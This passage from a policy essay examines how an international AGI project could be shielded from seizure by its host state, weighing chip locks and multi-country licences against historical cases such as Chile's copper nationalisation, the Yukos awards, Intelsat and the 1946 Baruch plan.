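The United States' fastest option would probably be to move the work to other chips, since jhallard estimates that it could hand a commercial data centre to a compliant laboratory within weeks. If the locks were only on the project's own chips, they might gain the other members a few weeks, or less if the government had prepared. A smaller host such as the Netherlands would find moving harder, because it has far fewer machines to requisition and other governments could stop new ones from arriving.

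Locks on almost every new AI chip would make moving much harder for the United States too. Emberson and Owen of Epoch AI have estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, four years after all new chips began to have locks, the chips without them would provide less than 4 percent of the total. But the locks would also be in machines that have nothing to do with the project, and any mistake or abuse would affect most of the world's AI.

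A host that seizes the chips can keep using them until their current allowance of computing runs out. If each allowance lasts a week and is renewed only when it runs out, a host that strikes at a random moment gets half a week of computing on average, during which it can copy any readable weights. Daily allowances would reduce the average to half a day, but would give the other members much less time to fix a fault before the machines stopped.

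### False alarms

Suppose each of nine countries fails to send its weekly message 1 percent of the time, because of a broken connection or an absent official. If all nine messages are required, the data centre would stop in 8.6 percent of weeks, or four or five times a year. If only six are required (*N* = 6), it would stop only when at least four countries fail in the same week, which would happen about once in 800,000 weeks if the failures were independent.

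Failures of shut-off keys held by different governments often would not be independent, because the countries would probably use the same software. In December 2018, an expired certificate in equipment from the Swedish company Ericsson cut off mobile data for the British operator O2, which had about 32 million users on its network. The software stopped working because its permission had run out, although nobody had meant to withdraw it. Service took about a day to return.

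Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup when the network fails. But a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after an ordinary blackout every chip would need new approval, perhaps while the members were in dispute. Flaws in the security blocks could also stop a chip that has permission. Each round of requests sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which worries operators of isolated data centres. That is more than enough for a 32-byte decryption key, though far too little for a large model's weights.

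Members can also misread events. Police entering the building might be seizing it, investigating a theft or responding to a fire. If governments have only a few days to decide, some may stop signing as a precaution. The members could agree that an on-site observer must report a seizure before any of them stops signing, but a competent host would detain the observer before they could report it.

### Blackmail

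A country that can stop the project can demand concessions for letting it continue. With *N* = 6, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could refuse to sign until they received a larger share of the profits. Some people would welcome this leverage. Aarne and Petrie note that a veto could let countries that are behind in AI make the leaders slow down or share their technology. Bostrom's holders would likewise halt the machines until they themselves judged that the project was respecting their contractual rights.

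Aarne and Petrie suggest two ways to limit abuse. A majority could extend the permission already in force when the members can't agree on new terms, so that no single country could force its terms on the others by refusing to agree. Or the chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states (the first row of the table, where *N* = 1), so all of those states would have to agree before anyone's machines stopped. The second option protects users well against foreign pressure, but not against seizure if the host is one of those states, because the host would sign its own licences.

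They also describe a more dangerous abuse, in which a state secretly frees its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's. Its rivals' machines stop while its own keep running, which gives it the monopoly the system was meant to prevent. A threshold that lets a small group halt the machines makes this easier.

If four of nine countries lost or deliberately deleted their signing keys, a data centre that needed messages from six of them could never run again unless the chips accepted replacement keys. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. They would also prevent a country from making a threat it could not take back, since everyone would know that it could recover its key.

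### What happens to the users

Halting a data centre would cut off people with no part in the dispute, as the directive of June 2026 did. By the time of a seizure, hospitals, banks and power companies might depend on the model. They would complain to the governments that had stopped signing, and this would give the host a strong argument for restoring service by force.

Stopping only the training of new models would harm users much less. Aarne and Petrie consider separating research chips, which would need continuing approval, from chips that serve customers, which would fall back on a basic set of permitted uses. They also suggest that chips could always be allowed to run certain models that the members had confirmed were safe, though they expect this guarantee to be very difficult to build into early versions. Such a guarantee would also leave a seizing state free to use every approved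 model, which might include the one it had seized the data centre to get.

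## What makes a host state keep its promise

A host state that could seize an AI project may still decide it gains more by leaving the project alone. It may decide differently a few years after signing the agreement, even if the terms have not changed.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign companies lose bargaining power after they invest. Before a company digs a mine, it can go elsewhere, so governments offer it low taxes and other generous terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and the government can demand a larger share or the whole mine. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages.

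A host state can greatly increase its share of a company's profits without seizing the company. Chile's share of foreign copper companies' pre-tax profits rose from 16 percent in 1930 to 69 percent in 1955, according to figures from Vernon in Moran's *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*.

An AI project, like a mine, loses bargaining power once it is built. Before it builds a data centre, it can ask several countries for cheap electricity and legal immunity. After it has spent tens of billions of dollars on one site, the host can reopen the terms. But a mine can produce ore for decades, whereas a data centre becomes outdated within a few years unless someone keeps supplying new chips. A host that wants those chips still has a reason to keep its promise.

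The political scientist Moran argues that power in an industry belongs to whoever controls the stage that is hardest for competitors to enter. Bolivia nationalised its tin mines after its revolution in 1952, but its complex ores still had to go to smelters in England and Texas that the former owners controlled. Advanced chips could give an AI project similar leverage over its host state, as long as the host needs more of them. The next shipment matters much less if the host wants the model already on the machines.

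### A simple condition for restraint

The economists Thomas and Worrall (1994) extended Vernon's idea with a model in which no court can enforce the agreement between a company and its host. The host keeps its word only if future cooperation is worth more than what it could take now. The following condition is a much simpler illustration in the same spirit. A host refrains from seizure while

*qV* − *L* ≤ *db*/(1 − *d*)

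Here *V* is the value of sole control, *q* is the chance that the seized part works, and *L* is the cost of retaliation. On the right, *b* is the yearly benefit of sharing the project, and *d* is the weight the host puts on next year compared with this one. This is the earlier formula for seizure, except that the value of leaving the project alone is now calculated year by year.

Suppose *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. Next year's benefit then counts as 0.9, the following year's as 0.81, and all future benefits together as 9. If *V* = 20, *L* = 3 and the host is certain that whatever it seizes will work (*q* = 1), seizure brings 17, which is more than 9, so the host seizes. If divided custody of the weights cuts *q* to 0.4, seizure brings 5, and the host leaves the project alone.

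| Value of sole control (*V*) | Chance it works (*q*) | Gain from seizure (*qV* − *L*) | Value of sharing | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 17 | 9 | seizes |
| 20 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 | refrains |
| 200 | 0.4 | 77 | 9 | seizes |
| 200 | 0.06 | 9 | 9 | just refrains |

The figure of 9 holds only if a host that seizes the project never shares in anything again. Allies may be more forgiving. If they resumed cooperation after three years, the host would lose only about 2.4 (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), and a *q* of 0.4 would no longer deter it.

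The host's decision also depends on its own estimate of *q*. A government that wrongly believes it can break the encryption may seize the project, fail to run the model, and leave everyone worse off. A safeguard can deter the host only if the host knows about it, though a secret one may still make a seizure fail. The other members therefore have a reason to show the host how the safeguards work, even though this may help its engineers look for weaknesses.

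### When the value rises suddenly

At *V* = 20, any *q* up to 0.6 deters the host. At *V* = 200, *q* has to be 0.06 or less. In the earlier example of split keys, a host whose four closest allies had yielded had a 34 percent chance of unlocking the model, which is low enough to deter it at *V* = 20 but far too high at *V* = 200.

The same pressure appeared in copper on a smaller scale. The American price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969 (Edwards 2025, *Expropriation Without Compensation*). Chile had bought only part of the industry by then, and the left complained that if the state had taken all of it in 1967, foreign companies would not have shared the windfall. After a later boom peaked in 2011, many governments again wanted more of the proceeds, according to BloombergNEF's *World's Richest Mines Slipping From Hands of Multinationals*. These governments were reacting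 to price rises that took years, whereas an AI project might become ten times as valuable in the months between one model and the next.

A host that leaves the project alone may be waiting for it to become more valuable. If the host expects *V* to rise from 20 to 200 next year, seizing the project now brings 17, while seizing it next year brings 197, which is worth about 177 today. Several years of good behaviour while the project is unproven are therefore weak evidence of what the host will do later. The other members need to test their safeguards against the value they expect the model to reach, preferably before they install the machines.

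Giving the host a share that grows with the project can help. If *b* rises tenfold along with *V*, the right side of the condition rises from 9 to 90, and any *q* up to about 0.46 is enough to deter the host at *V* = 200. A fixed yearly rent would not raise the right side as *V* grows. Even modest growth matters to a patient host. If its benefit rises by 5 percent a year, the right side is about 17.2, just enough to deter it at *V* = 20 even without divided custody. But the other members have to pay for this, and the host must believe that they will keep paying once they no longer need its site.

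### A leader who expects no later rounds

A country receives the benefits of sharing over many years, but its current leader decides whether to give them up. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or doesn't much care what happens afterwards, may put a weight of only 0.5 on next year. The right side then falls from 9 to 1. With *V* = 20 and *L* = 3, *q* would have to be 0.2 or less. For a leader who puts no weight on the future, the limit is 0.15, and it is above zero only because of the immediate loss from retaliation.

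Unstable governments do not necessarily seize more. Minor repeated an earlier statistical study of expropriation in developing countries, and his results cast doubt on a link with political instability. He suggested economic performance as an alternative explanation. Officials, courts and parties may also restrain a leader because they expect to remain in place after the next election.

A leader with a secure job could reach the same conclusion about AGI. If sole control of it gave one state a lasting advantage over the others, that state might never again need their cooperation or fear their retaliation. With *L* = 0 and no value in further sharing, any chance of success would be worth taking. The leader's belief could easily be wrong, since other countries might have comparable models or nuclear weapons, but the seizure would happen before anyone had proved it wrong. Against such a leader,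 safeguards that physically prevent the model from running are much more useful than promises of future benefits.

### Copper companies in Chile

Kennecott, an American company, owned El Teniente in Chile, the largest underground copper mine in the world. In the 1950s its managers saw nationalisation coming and tried to make it as expensive as possible. *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (Theodore Moran, 1973) examines what they did, using company records and interviews with senior managers.

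In 1967 Kennecott sold 51 percent of its Chilean copper mine to the state for $80 million, but kept a contract to run it. It lent the $80 million back to the new joint company for an expansion. *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses*, a 2011 blog history, reports that Kennecott insured the loan with the US government and had the Chilean state guarantee it under New York law. The Export-Import Bank, which the US government owns, lent another $110 million. The joint company then signed long-term contracts to sell copper abroad, and sold the right to collect $30 million of the payments to European banks and $15 million to Japanese institutions.

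Anyone who took the mine would now have to deal with all these lenders. Robert Haldeman, who ran Kennecott's Chilean operations, said the aim was to ensure that nobody could expropriate the company "without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

The deal also posed little risk to Kennecott, which put in no new money of its own. Its tax rate fell from over 80 percent to 44 percent.

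Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970 after promising to nationalise the mines. In July 1971 the Chilean Congress unanimously passed a constitutional amendment nationalising them. Edwards explains that Allende's lawyers chose an amendment because an ordinary law might not have cancelled the contracts with the American companies. The government agreed to pay the mines' book value, but subtracted all profits above 12 percent a year since 1955. By this calculation, El Teniente owed Chile $310 million.

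Kennecott lost control of the mine but did well financially. Between 1964 and 1970 it made about $115 million in profits from Chile on an investment with an initial book value of $69 million. Moran puts its compensation at no less than $93 million, the guaranteed loan plus interest. Because of the network of guarantees and lenders, Chile would have harmed itself by repudiating that debt.

Lenders and customers had little reason to fight for Kennecott itself. Chile's state copper company took over the mines along with the joint companies' debts, which totaled about $700 million, so a European bank that wanted repayment could be content with the new debtor. Customers could still get copper. Chile's mines produced 712,000 tons in 1971, about two-thirds of what the companies had planned but 13 percent more than in the companies' best year.

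The managers had also misjudged whom they would have to deter. Moran notes that when they drew up the plan, people in Santiago expected the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, for whom some extra foreign pressure might be decisive. Nobody had anticipated a mass movement for nationalisation that would draw in those parties too.

Chile stood to gain a lot even after paying its creditors. The CIA estimated that nationalisation could bring the country about $600 million in extra foreign exchange between 1971 and 1976, if it compensated the companies at book value and kept production up. With no compensation and no fall in production, which the agency thought unlikely, the gain would be $1.2 billion.

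Retaliation did follow. *Chile*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, describes how American banks sharply reduced short-term loans, the Export-Import Bank indefinitely deferred new ones, and Congress told American representatives at international lenders to vote against countries that expropriated without compensation. But in September 1970, ten months before the amendment, President Nixon had already decided to try to keep Allende from taking office. A penalty does not deter a government that expects to suffer it whatever it does. An AI project's members would therefore need to maintain some cooperation with the host that they could credibly threaten to withdraw.

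The final settlements came only after the military coup of September 1973, when the new rulers wanted better relations with Washington. Kennecott received $68 million against a claim of $276 million. Anaconda, the other large American copper company, received $253 million against a claim of $325 million. It had relied more on persuading Chileans that its investments were good for the country. Neither company got its mines back. The settlement figures are a poor test of the two strategies because the guaranteed loan had already protected much of Kennecott's money.

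Foreign loans and long-term contracts could similarly protect investors' money in an AI project, but they would protect the project's independence only if the lenders or customers cared who ran it. If the host state seized the project, a bank that held its debt might be satisfied with a government guarantee. A foreign government that relied on the model for its own defence would have a much stronger reason to object.

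### What an investment treaty can recover

Governments have signed thousands of investment treaties to reassure foreign companies like Kennecott. These usually let an investor take the host state to international arbitration if the state expropriates its property without compensation, but they rarely let the investor keep control of the property. Under the United States' 2012 model treaty, arbitrators may order a state to return property, but the state can choose to pay instead.

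The dispute over Yukos shows how long even the payment can take. In the mid-2000s the Russian state dismantled Yukos, once the country's largest oil company, through tax demands, asset seizures and bankruptcy. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that the state oil company Rosneft ended up with Yukos's main production unit at a discount of more than 60 percent.

In July 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the former majority shareholders of Yukos just over $50 billion, still the largest award of its kind. They had cut the sum by 25 percent because of Yukos's own tax conduct, according to BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026). Russia spent more than a decade trying to have Dutch courts annul the awards and lost its final appeal in October 2025. By then interest had raised the total to more than $65 billion, according to the shareholders' holding company,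 quoted in Associated Press' *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia’s final appeal in $50B Yukos case* (2025).

The shareholders still have to find Russian property abroad and persuade local courts to let them take it. In March 2026, an English judge approved enforcement, except for the award of legal costs, and Russia appealed. The Court of Appeal made Russia put up nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. In the United States, an appeals court sent the case back to a lower court in December 2025 without deciding whether Russia had immunity, according to MRLLP's *D.C. Circuit Clears Way for $50 Billion Yukos Enforcement to Resume*.

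The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) thinks the shareholders have little chance of recovering the full amount, because it is so large and Russia obstructs attempts to seize its assets. Other creditors are looking for the same kind of property. Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) describes three claims in Finland against Russia and the gas company Gazprom, worth more than €25 billion in total. In one, the Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz is seeking €4.9 billion and had frozen a little over €35 million of Russian property there, less than 1 percent of its claim.

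Delay also makes the penalty matter less to the host. The Yukos debt grew by about 30 percent in the 11 years after the award, but a government with *d* = 0.9 values a payment due in 11 years at only 31 percent of its face value. Even if Russia had been certain to pay in full in 2025, such a government would have seen the debt in 2014 as equivalent to paying about 41 percent of the award immediately. The chance of never paying lowers that figure further.

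Prompt and full compensation might not deter the seizure of an AI project either. Treaties generally set compensation at the property's market value just before the expropriation. Suppose investors think a project is worth 20, while the host has seen secret test results and thinks sole control will soon be worth 200. The host could pay the full 20, lose another 3 to retaliation, and still gain 177.

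Many shareholders would have no claim under an investment treaty. These treaties protect foreign investors, so Americans who owned shares in an American laboratory would have to rely on the US Constitution. The United States has investment treaties with about 40 countries, but not with Britain, Germany or Japan. Its recent treaties also exempt any measure that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and a government seizing an advanced AI project would almost certainly invoke that exemption.

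### Shareholders as defenders

The influential shareholders in Bostrom's proposed AGI corporation might prevent a seizure. Bostrom compares them to the prominent local business families that multinationals bring in as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries where the law is uncertain. Owners may also fear that once a government takes one company's property, it will find it easier to take other people's.

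Local partners have advantages over foreign lenders. They can telephone a minister, fund an opposition party or warn the company before a seizure. Bostrom observes that American arms manufacturers have protected themselves quite successfully by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. But he concedes that an AGI company might be more exposed, because its profits could be enormous, it would employ few people relative to its value, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment.

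Chile's conservatives had strong reasons to defend private property in 1971, and they did so without defending the American companies. They had the nationalisation amendment restricted to large copper mines, so that it would not affect smaller mines, factories or farms, and then voted for it. Edwards quotes their senator Francisco Bulnes as saying that they did not oppose nationalising the large mines, provided the terms were reasonably fair. An American Congress could similarly pass a law that covered only one AGI company and promise to leave everyone else's property alone. Legislators who owned shares in that company would have a reason to resist that Chile's conservatives mostly lacked, though how hard they resisted would depend on how much they expected to lose.

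A government that seized the project could fully compensate influential domestic shareholders. Suppose the company's shares are worth 20 and these people own a quarter of them, worth 5. If the government expects sole control to bring in 200, it could pay them 10, twice what their shares are worth, and keep 190 before any losses from retaliation. It could offer some of them more in contracts or public office. Wide shareholding makes a seizure more expensive, but a state that expects to keep all the future gains can buy off almost any shareholder whose only interest is money.

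The promise may not be worth much to shareholders, though, because it comes from a leader who has just broken an agreement with their company. Once that leader controls a powerful AI, he or she may have little reason to keep paying people whose support is no longer needed. In 1969 Anaconda accepted Chilean state bonds as payment for 51 percent of two of its mines. By October 1971 an American official was warning that Chile might use the excess-profits ruling to default on about $185 million it still owed the copper companies for their shares. Careful shareholders would therefore ask for cash in advance, which even a rich government might struggle to raise if it had to pay out of gains it had not yet made. Less careful shareholders might accept the promise because they expected the others to accept and did not want to be left out.

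Money also matters less to some people than to others. Bostrom points out that in the most optimistic scenarios, even a tiny stake in AGI could satisfy almost any material want. He raises this as a possible reason not to bother about wider shareholding, but it also suggests that a government seizing the project could buy off many investors with a very small part of the proceeds. People who want influence or status are harder to buy off, because a leader can't give all of them the top position. A rival politician or a very ambitious billionaire might resist a seizure that would make someone else permanently more powerful, however much money they were offered. Bostrom's proposal gives such people votes as well as dividends, but a seizure would take those votes away.

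Foreign shareholders are harder to buy off with domestic favours, and a seizure that hurt several governments' investment funds would draw those governments into the dispute. But foreign shareholders can't vote the host's leaders out, and their shares give the host more to gain from a seizure, since it could confiscate them and compensate only its own citizens. If foreigners own 60 percent of the company, the government can offer domestic shareholders a larger stake in the seized project than they had before. To deter a seizure, the threat of retaliation would have to outweigh that gain.

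Spreading the shares very widely creates a different difficulty, because small shareholders are less likely to fight a seizure. A family with a tenth of the company will hire lawyers and call senators, while someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund may not even know about them. Bostrom nevertheless suggests that public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds should own part of the company, so that fewer people feel left out and resent its profits. This could make a populist campaign for confiscation less attractive. It would do less to prevent the takeover that Porcaro imagines, in which the government takes only the special shares that control the company. Pension funds would keep their ordinary stock, which might even rise if the government then gave the company large contracts.

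## Whether host states would agree to these limits

A host agreement protects the project only if a government signs it, and foreign key holders can switch off a data centre only if the host government allows the switch to be installed. A government's demands in return would depend on how well it could do without the project. The United States could develop AGI alone. Middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea probably couldn't, but they make things that American laboratories need. Small neutral states can offer little except land, stable courts and a good reputation.

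### The offer to the United States

MacAskill's note for Forethought sets out terms that the US government might accept. Partners would share the cost. Foreign researchers who would otherwise be nervous about helping one country dominate the rest might join, and leading American researchers might be more willing to work for a government project and accept its security rules. Countries in the supply chain would give the project priority for advanced chips, help expand production, and perhaps stop selling the best chips to anyone else.

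Sharing the cost would still leave the United States paying more than half of it. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The United States would take 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent. Another 23 percent would be for sale, and 10 percent would go to countries that follow the project's rules. If those countries pay nothing, the investors have to cover their part, and the United States would pay about $578 billion for a $1 trillion run. Private investors currently finance the American laboratories, so sharing the cost would appeal mainly to a government that had already decided to pay for AGI itself.

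MacAskill also lists threats other countries could make. They could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or sell them to China instead. They could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival "Airbus for AGI". Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. He concedes that many of these demands go far beyond what governments would consider today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He also thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the terms require so little of the United States.

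### What the votes allow

The terms require little of the United States. It could settle ordinary matters alone and block any major decision, because major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the other voters have at most 48 percent between them. MacAskill's draft treaty counts enforcing the members' agreements as a major decision, so if the United States broke the treaty, it could veto the response. The other founders would then have to rely on their key shares and kill switches.

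MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this rule and counts only votes. Companies that buy equity get no votes, so if they bought all of the 23 percent on sale, and the rest of the equity carried votes, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It could then make every decision alone, including amending the treaty. Other countries would have to buy more than one percentage point of the equity to prevent this. The founders' separate consent is therefore the plan's most important limit on American power, and allied negotiators should insist that the treaty include it.

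Bostrom asks less of the US government, which would promise not to expropriate the AGI corporation. He would prefer the promise to be written into laws and treaties, but he thinks informal pledges that leaders repeat from time to time would be better than nothing. Such pledges would be easy for a president to make and for a successor to drop. Letting China buy up to 20 percent of the corporation would be harder, because a US government committee reviews foreign investments and can block them or restrict the investor's voting rights.

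### What the United States gave up in Intelsat

MacAskill borrows his terms from Intelsat because the United States once accepted something similar. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, traces how this happened. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to a worldwide satellite system because he wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and influence in developing countries. The United States could have built the system alone, and no ally was pressing it to share. But imposing a system on the countries it hoped to win over would have undermined that aim, and it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or allow them.

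In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to set up a communications satellite system with other countries. Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia joined the United States in an interim agreement in August 1964. The members negotiated a permanent agreement between 1969 and 1971, and it took effect in 1973.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
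|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

Even in 1964 the allies had some power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

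After 1973, the United States still had the largest vote in Intelsat, whose headquarters were in Washington, and the only Western rockets that could launch the satellites. When France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie communications satellite, it agreed only on the condition that they not use it commercially. The Europeans responded by developing their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

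Intelsat shows that a leading power will sometimes agree in advance to lose its majority, but it is much weaker evidence that such a power would give up AGI. American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they traded influence they were likely to lose for control over the early choices, such as which type of satellite to use. Armed forces kept separate systems for their secrets. The United States also had no reason to seize Intelsat, because the satellites earned money only when other countries' ground stations used them. A government that seized an AGI project, by contrast, could run the model without any partner's help.

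### Why the plan of 1946 failed

Nuclear weapons are closer to AGI in the advantage they give a state that alone has them. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. The plan kept the international authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had proposed, but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working.

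Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and the Security Council veto would stay. Neither side wanted to make the first concession. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own nuclear programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

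The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A different sequence might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The American Congress was also unwilling to share, and in August 1946 it passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped make the first bombs.

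An AGI treaty would face the same dispute over who goes first. If the United States kept full control until the locks and split keys were working, its partners would have to stop their own large training runs in exchange for only a promise. If it handed over control first, it would depend on untested safeguards. MacAskill makes the problem easier by starting with nine countries that are mostly allies already. China would then be in the position the Soviet Union once held. He invites China to join later but does not expect the United States to accept it as a founder.

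### Washington in 2026

The current American government offers its allies a partnership without shared control. On 23 June 2026 the State Department published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay by Helberg (2026), its under secretary for economic affairs. He argued that countries which each build their own computers, data and models would spend billions on copies of last year's technology. He recommended Pax Silica, an American-led coalition in which one partner contributes computing power, another minerals, and others talent or capital. He predicted that only American firms would be at the frontier and that they would keep the profits.

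Helberg criticized national copies and did not discuss joint custody of a single model. But in his coalition the partners are suppliers and customers, with no vote on how anyone uses the models. When the essay appeared, the order of 12 June still barred foreigners, including allies, from Anthropic's best models. He also wrote that a model would be obsolete within a year, and if Washington believed that, it would lose little by sharing custody of one.

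Officials have also avoided firm commitments at home. Under the voluntary framework in Trump's order of June 2026, the government would see the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing would be incompatible with MacAskill's project, whose members would all have a say over the model.

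*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the US president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The US government also uses AI for espionage and cyberattacks. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations) mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. An American president who accepted joint control would give Canada and South Korea a say in such work.

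The best-known call for restraint would further strengthen the American government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called on Congress in November to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but keep its export controls. He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Someone with that fear would probably welcome allied help but hesitate to let allies switch off American machines.

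These proposals don't rule out protection against seizure, because a government can have the power to stop a project without being able to seize it. But evaluators with the same access as employees would learn where the weights are and how the security works, which would make seizure easier for a government that employed them. An international project could reduce that risk by drawing its evaluators from several member states.

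Even this domestic plan has little support so far. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate in September, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. The Congress elected in November is keener on regulation, but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*. A treaty sharing control with foreigners would be harder still, since it needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Politicians might change their minds after a serious accident or a frightening leap in AI ability, and MacAskill wrote his note partly so that a worked-out plan would exist if they did.

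### Countries with chips and customers

The allies have more to bargain with than they had in the 1960s. European governments considered building a rival satellite system then, but concluded that they lacked the technology. Today the Netherlands has ASML, whose most advanced machines no other company can make, and South Korean companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. By Bostrom's figures, about 74 percent of the world economy is outside the United States, so American laboratories also want foreign customers.

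This leverage is hard to use quickly, because American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. Taiwan could have a faster effect by holding back finished chips, but it relies on American protection from China. MacAskill also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. The United States can also retaliate, because ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013.

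Closing a market to American AI would be quicker, but it would hurt the country that did it. A hospital or bank that had built its work around an American model would lose it at once, while competitors elsewhere kept theirs. The threat would be stronger if the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea made it together, and if an adequate substitute existed. Open-weight models may be an adequate substitute for ordinary business, though not for the military uses that governments care about most.

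Negotiating as a bloc helped the Europeans in the Intelsat talks. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States. Their bargaining power may not last, because the United States could build its own chip industry or acquire enough chips to reach AGI. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. If the coalition waits until American officials are convinced AGI is near, the United States may already have bought the chips it needs.

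Middle powers would probably accept these limits fairly readily. A Dutch government that hosted one of the project's data centres, for example, would gain investment, votes and access to the model. In return, it would give up the chance to seize a site that it might not be able to run alone. If it stayed out, it would risk having no say over AGI. It would be more likely to object to the data centre's demand for electricity, or to insist on its own safety rules, than to reject the limits.

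### Neutral ground

A small state has even less reason to seize the project, because it has few spare chips to run a captured model on. Hosting the project also brings it jobs, tax from local suppliers and diplomatic weight, as hosting international organisations in Geneva has for Switzerland. However, a stronger country could use the host to get what it wants from the project.

Switzerland's bank secrecy gave way in this way after American prosecutors accused UBS, the country's largest bank, of helping Americans evade tax. In February 2009 the Swiss regulator had UBS hand over data on fewer than 300 clients, and in August the Swiss government agreed to provide details of about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court ruled in January 2010 that the agreement was not a sufficient legal basis for this, but parliament provided one by approving the agreement that June. UBS had a large business in the United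 States and might not have survived a criminal conviction there. If Switzerland hosted an AI project with American customers, the US government would have the same leverage over Switzerland.

A larger state can also use neutral ground without the public knowing. For decades the Swiss firm Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments that trusted it partly because it was Swiss. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and arranged for many of the machines to use encryption that was easy to break. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

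The remaining danger is that another state invades the host. Germany invaded Luxembourg in 1914 and 1940, although the great powers had guaranteed its neutrality in a treaty of 1867. Small states are better suited to hosting an encrypted backup, a key share or the seat of an arbitration panel than a large data centre, because the first three need little electricity and would not give an invader a working model.

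### Uranium in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has accepted limits on a valuable and sensitive asset, a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted the reserve so that a country whose supplier cut it off for political reasons would not need to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. The agency's board approved the reserve in 2010, Kazakhstan signed an agreement to host it in 2015, and the uranium arrived in late 2019.

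The IAEA owns the 90 tonnes of uranium stored in a building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan guards the uranium, applies its own safety and security rules, and must let the agency send it to a qualifying buyer. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China. If both refused passage, the uranium would be very hard to deliver even if Kazakhstan kept every promise.

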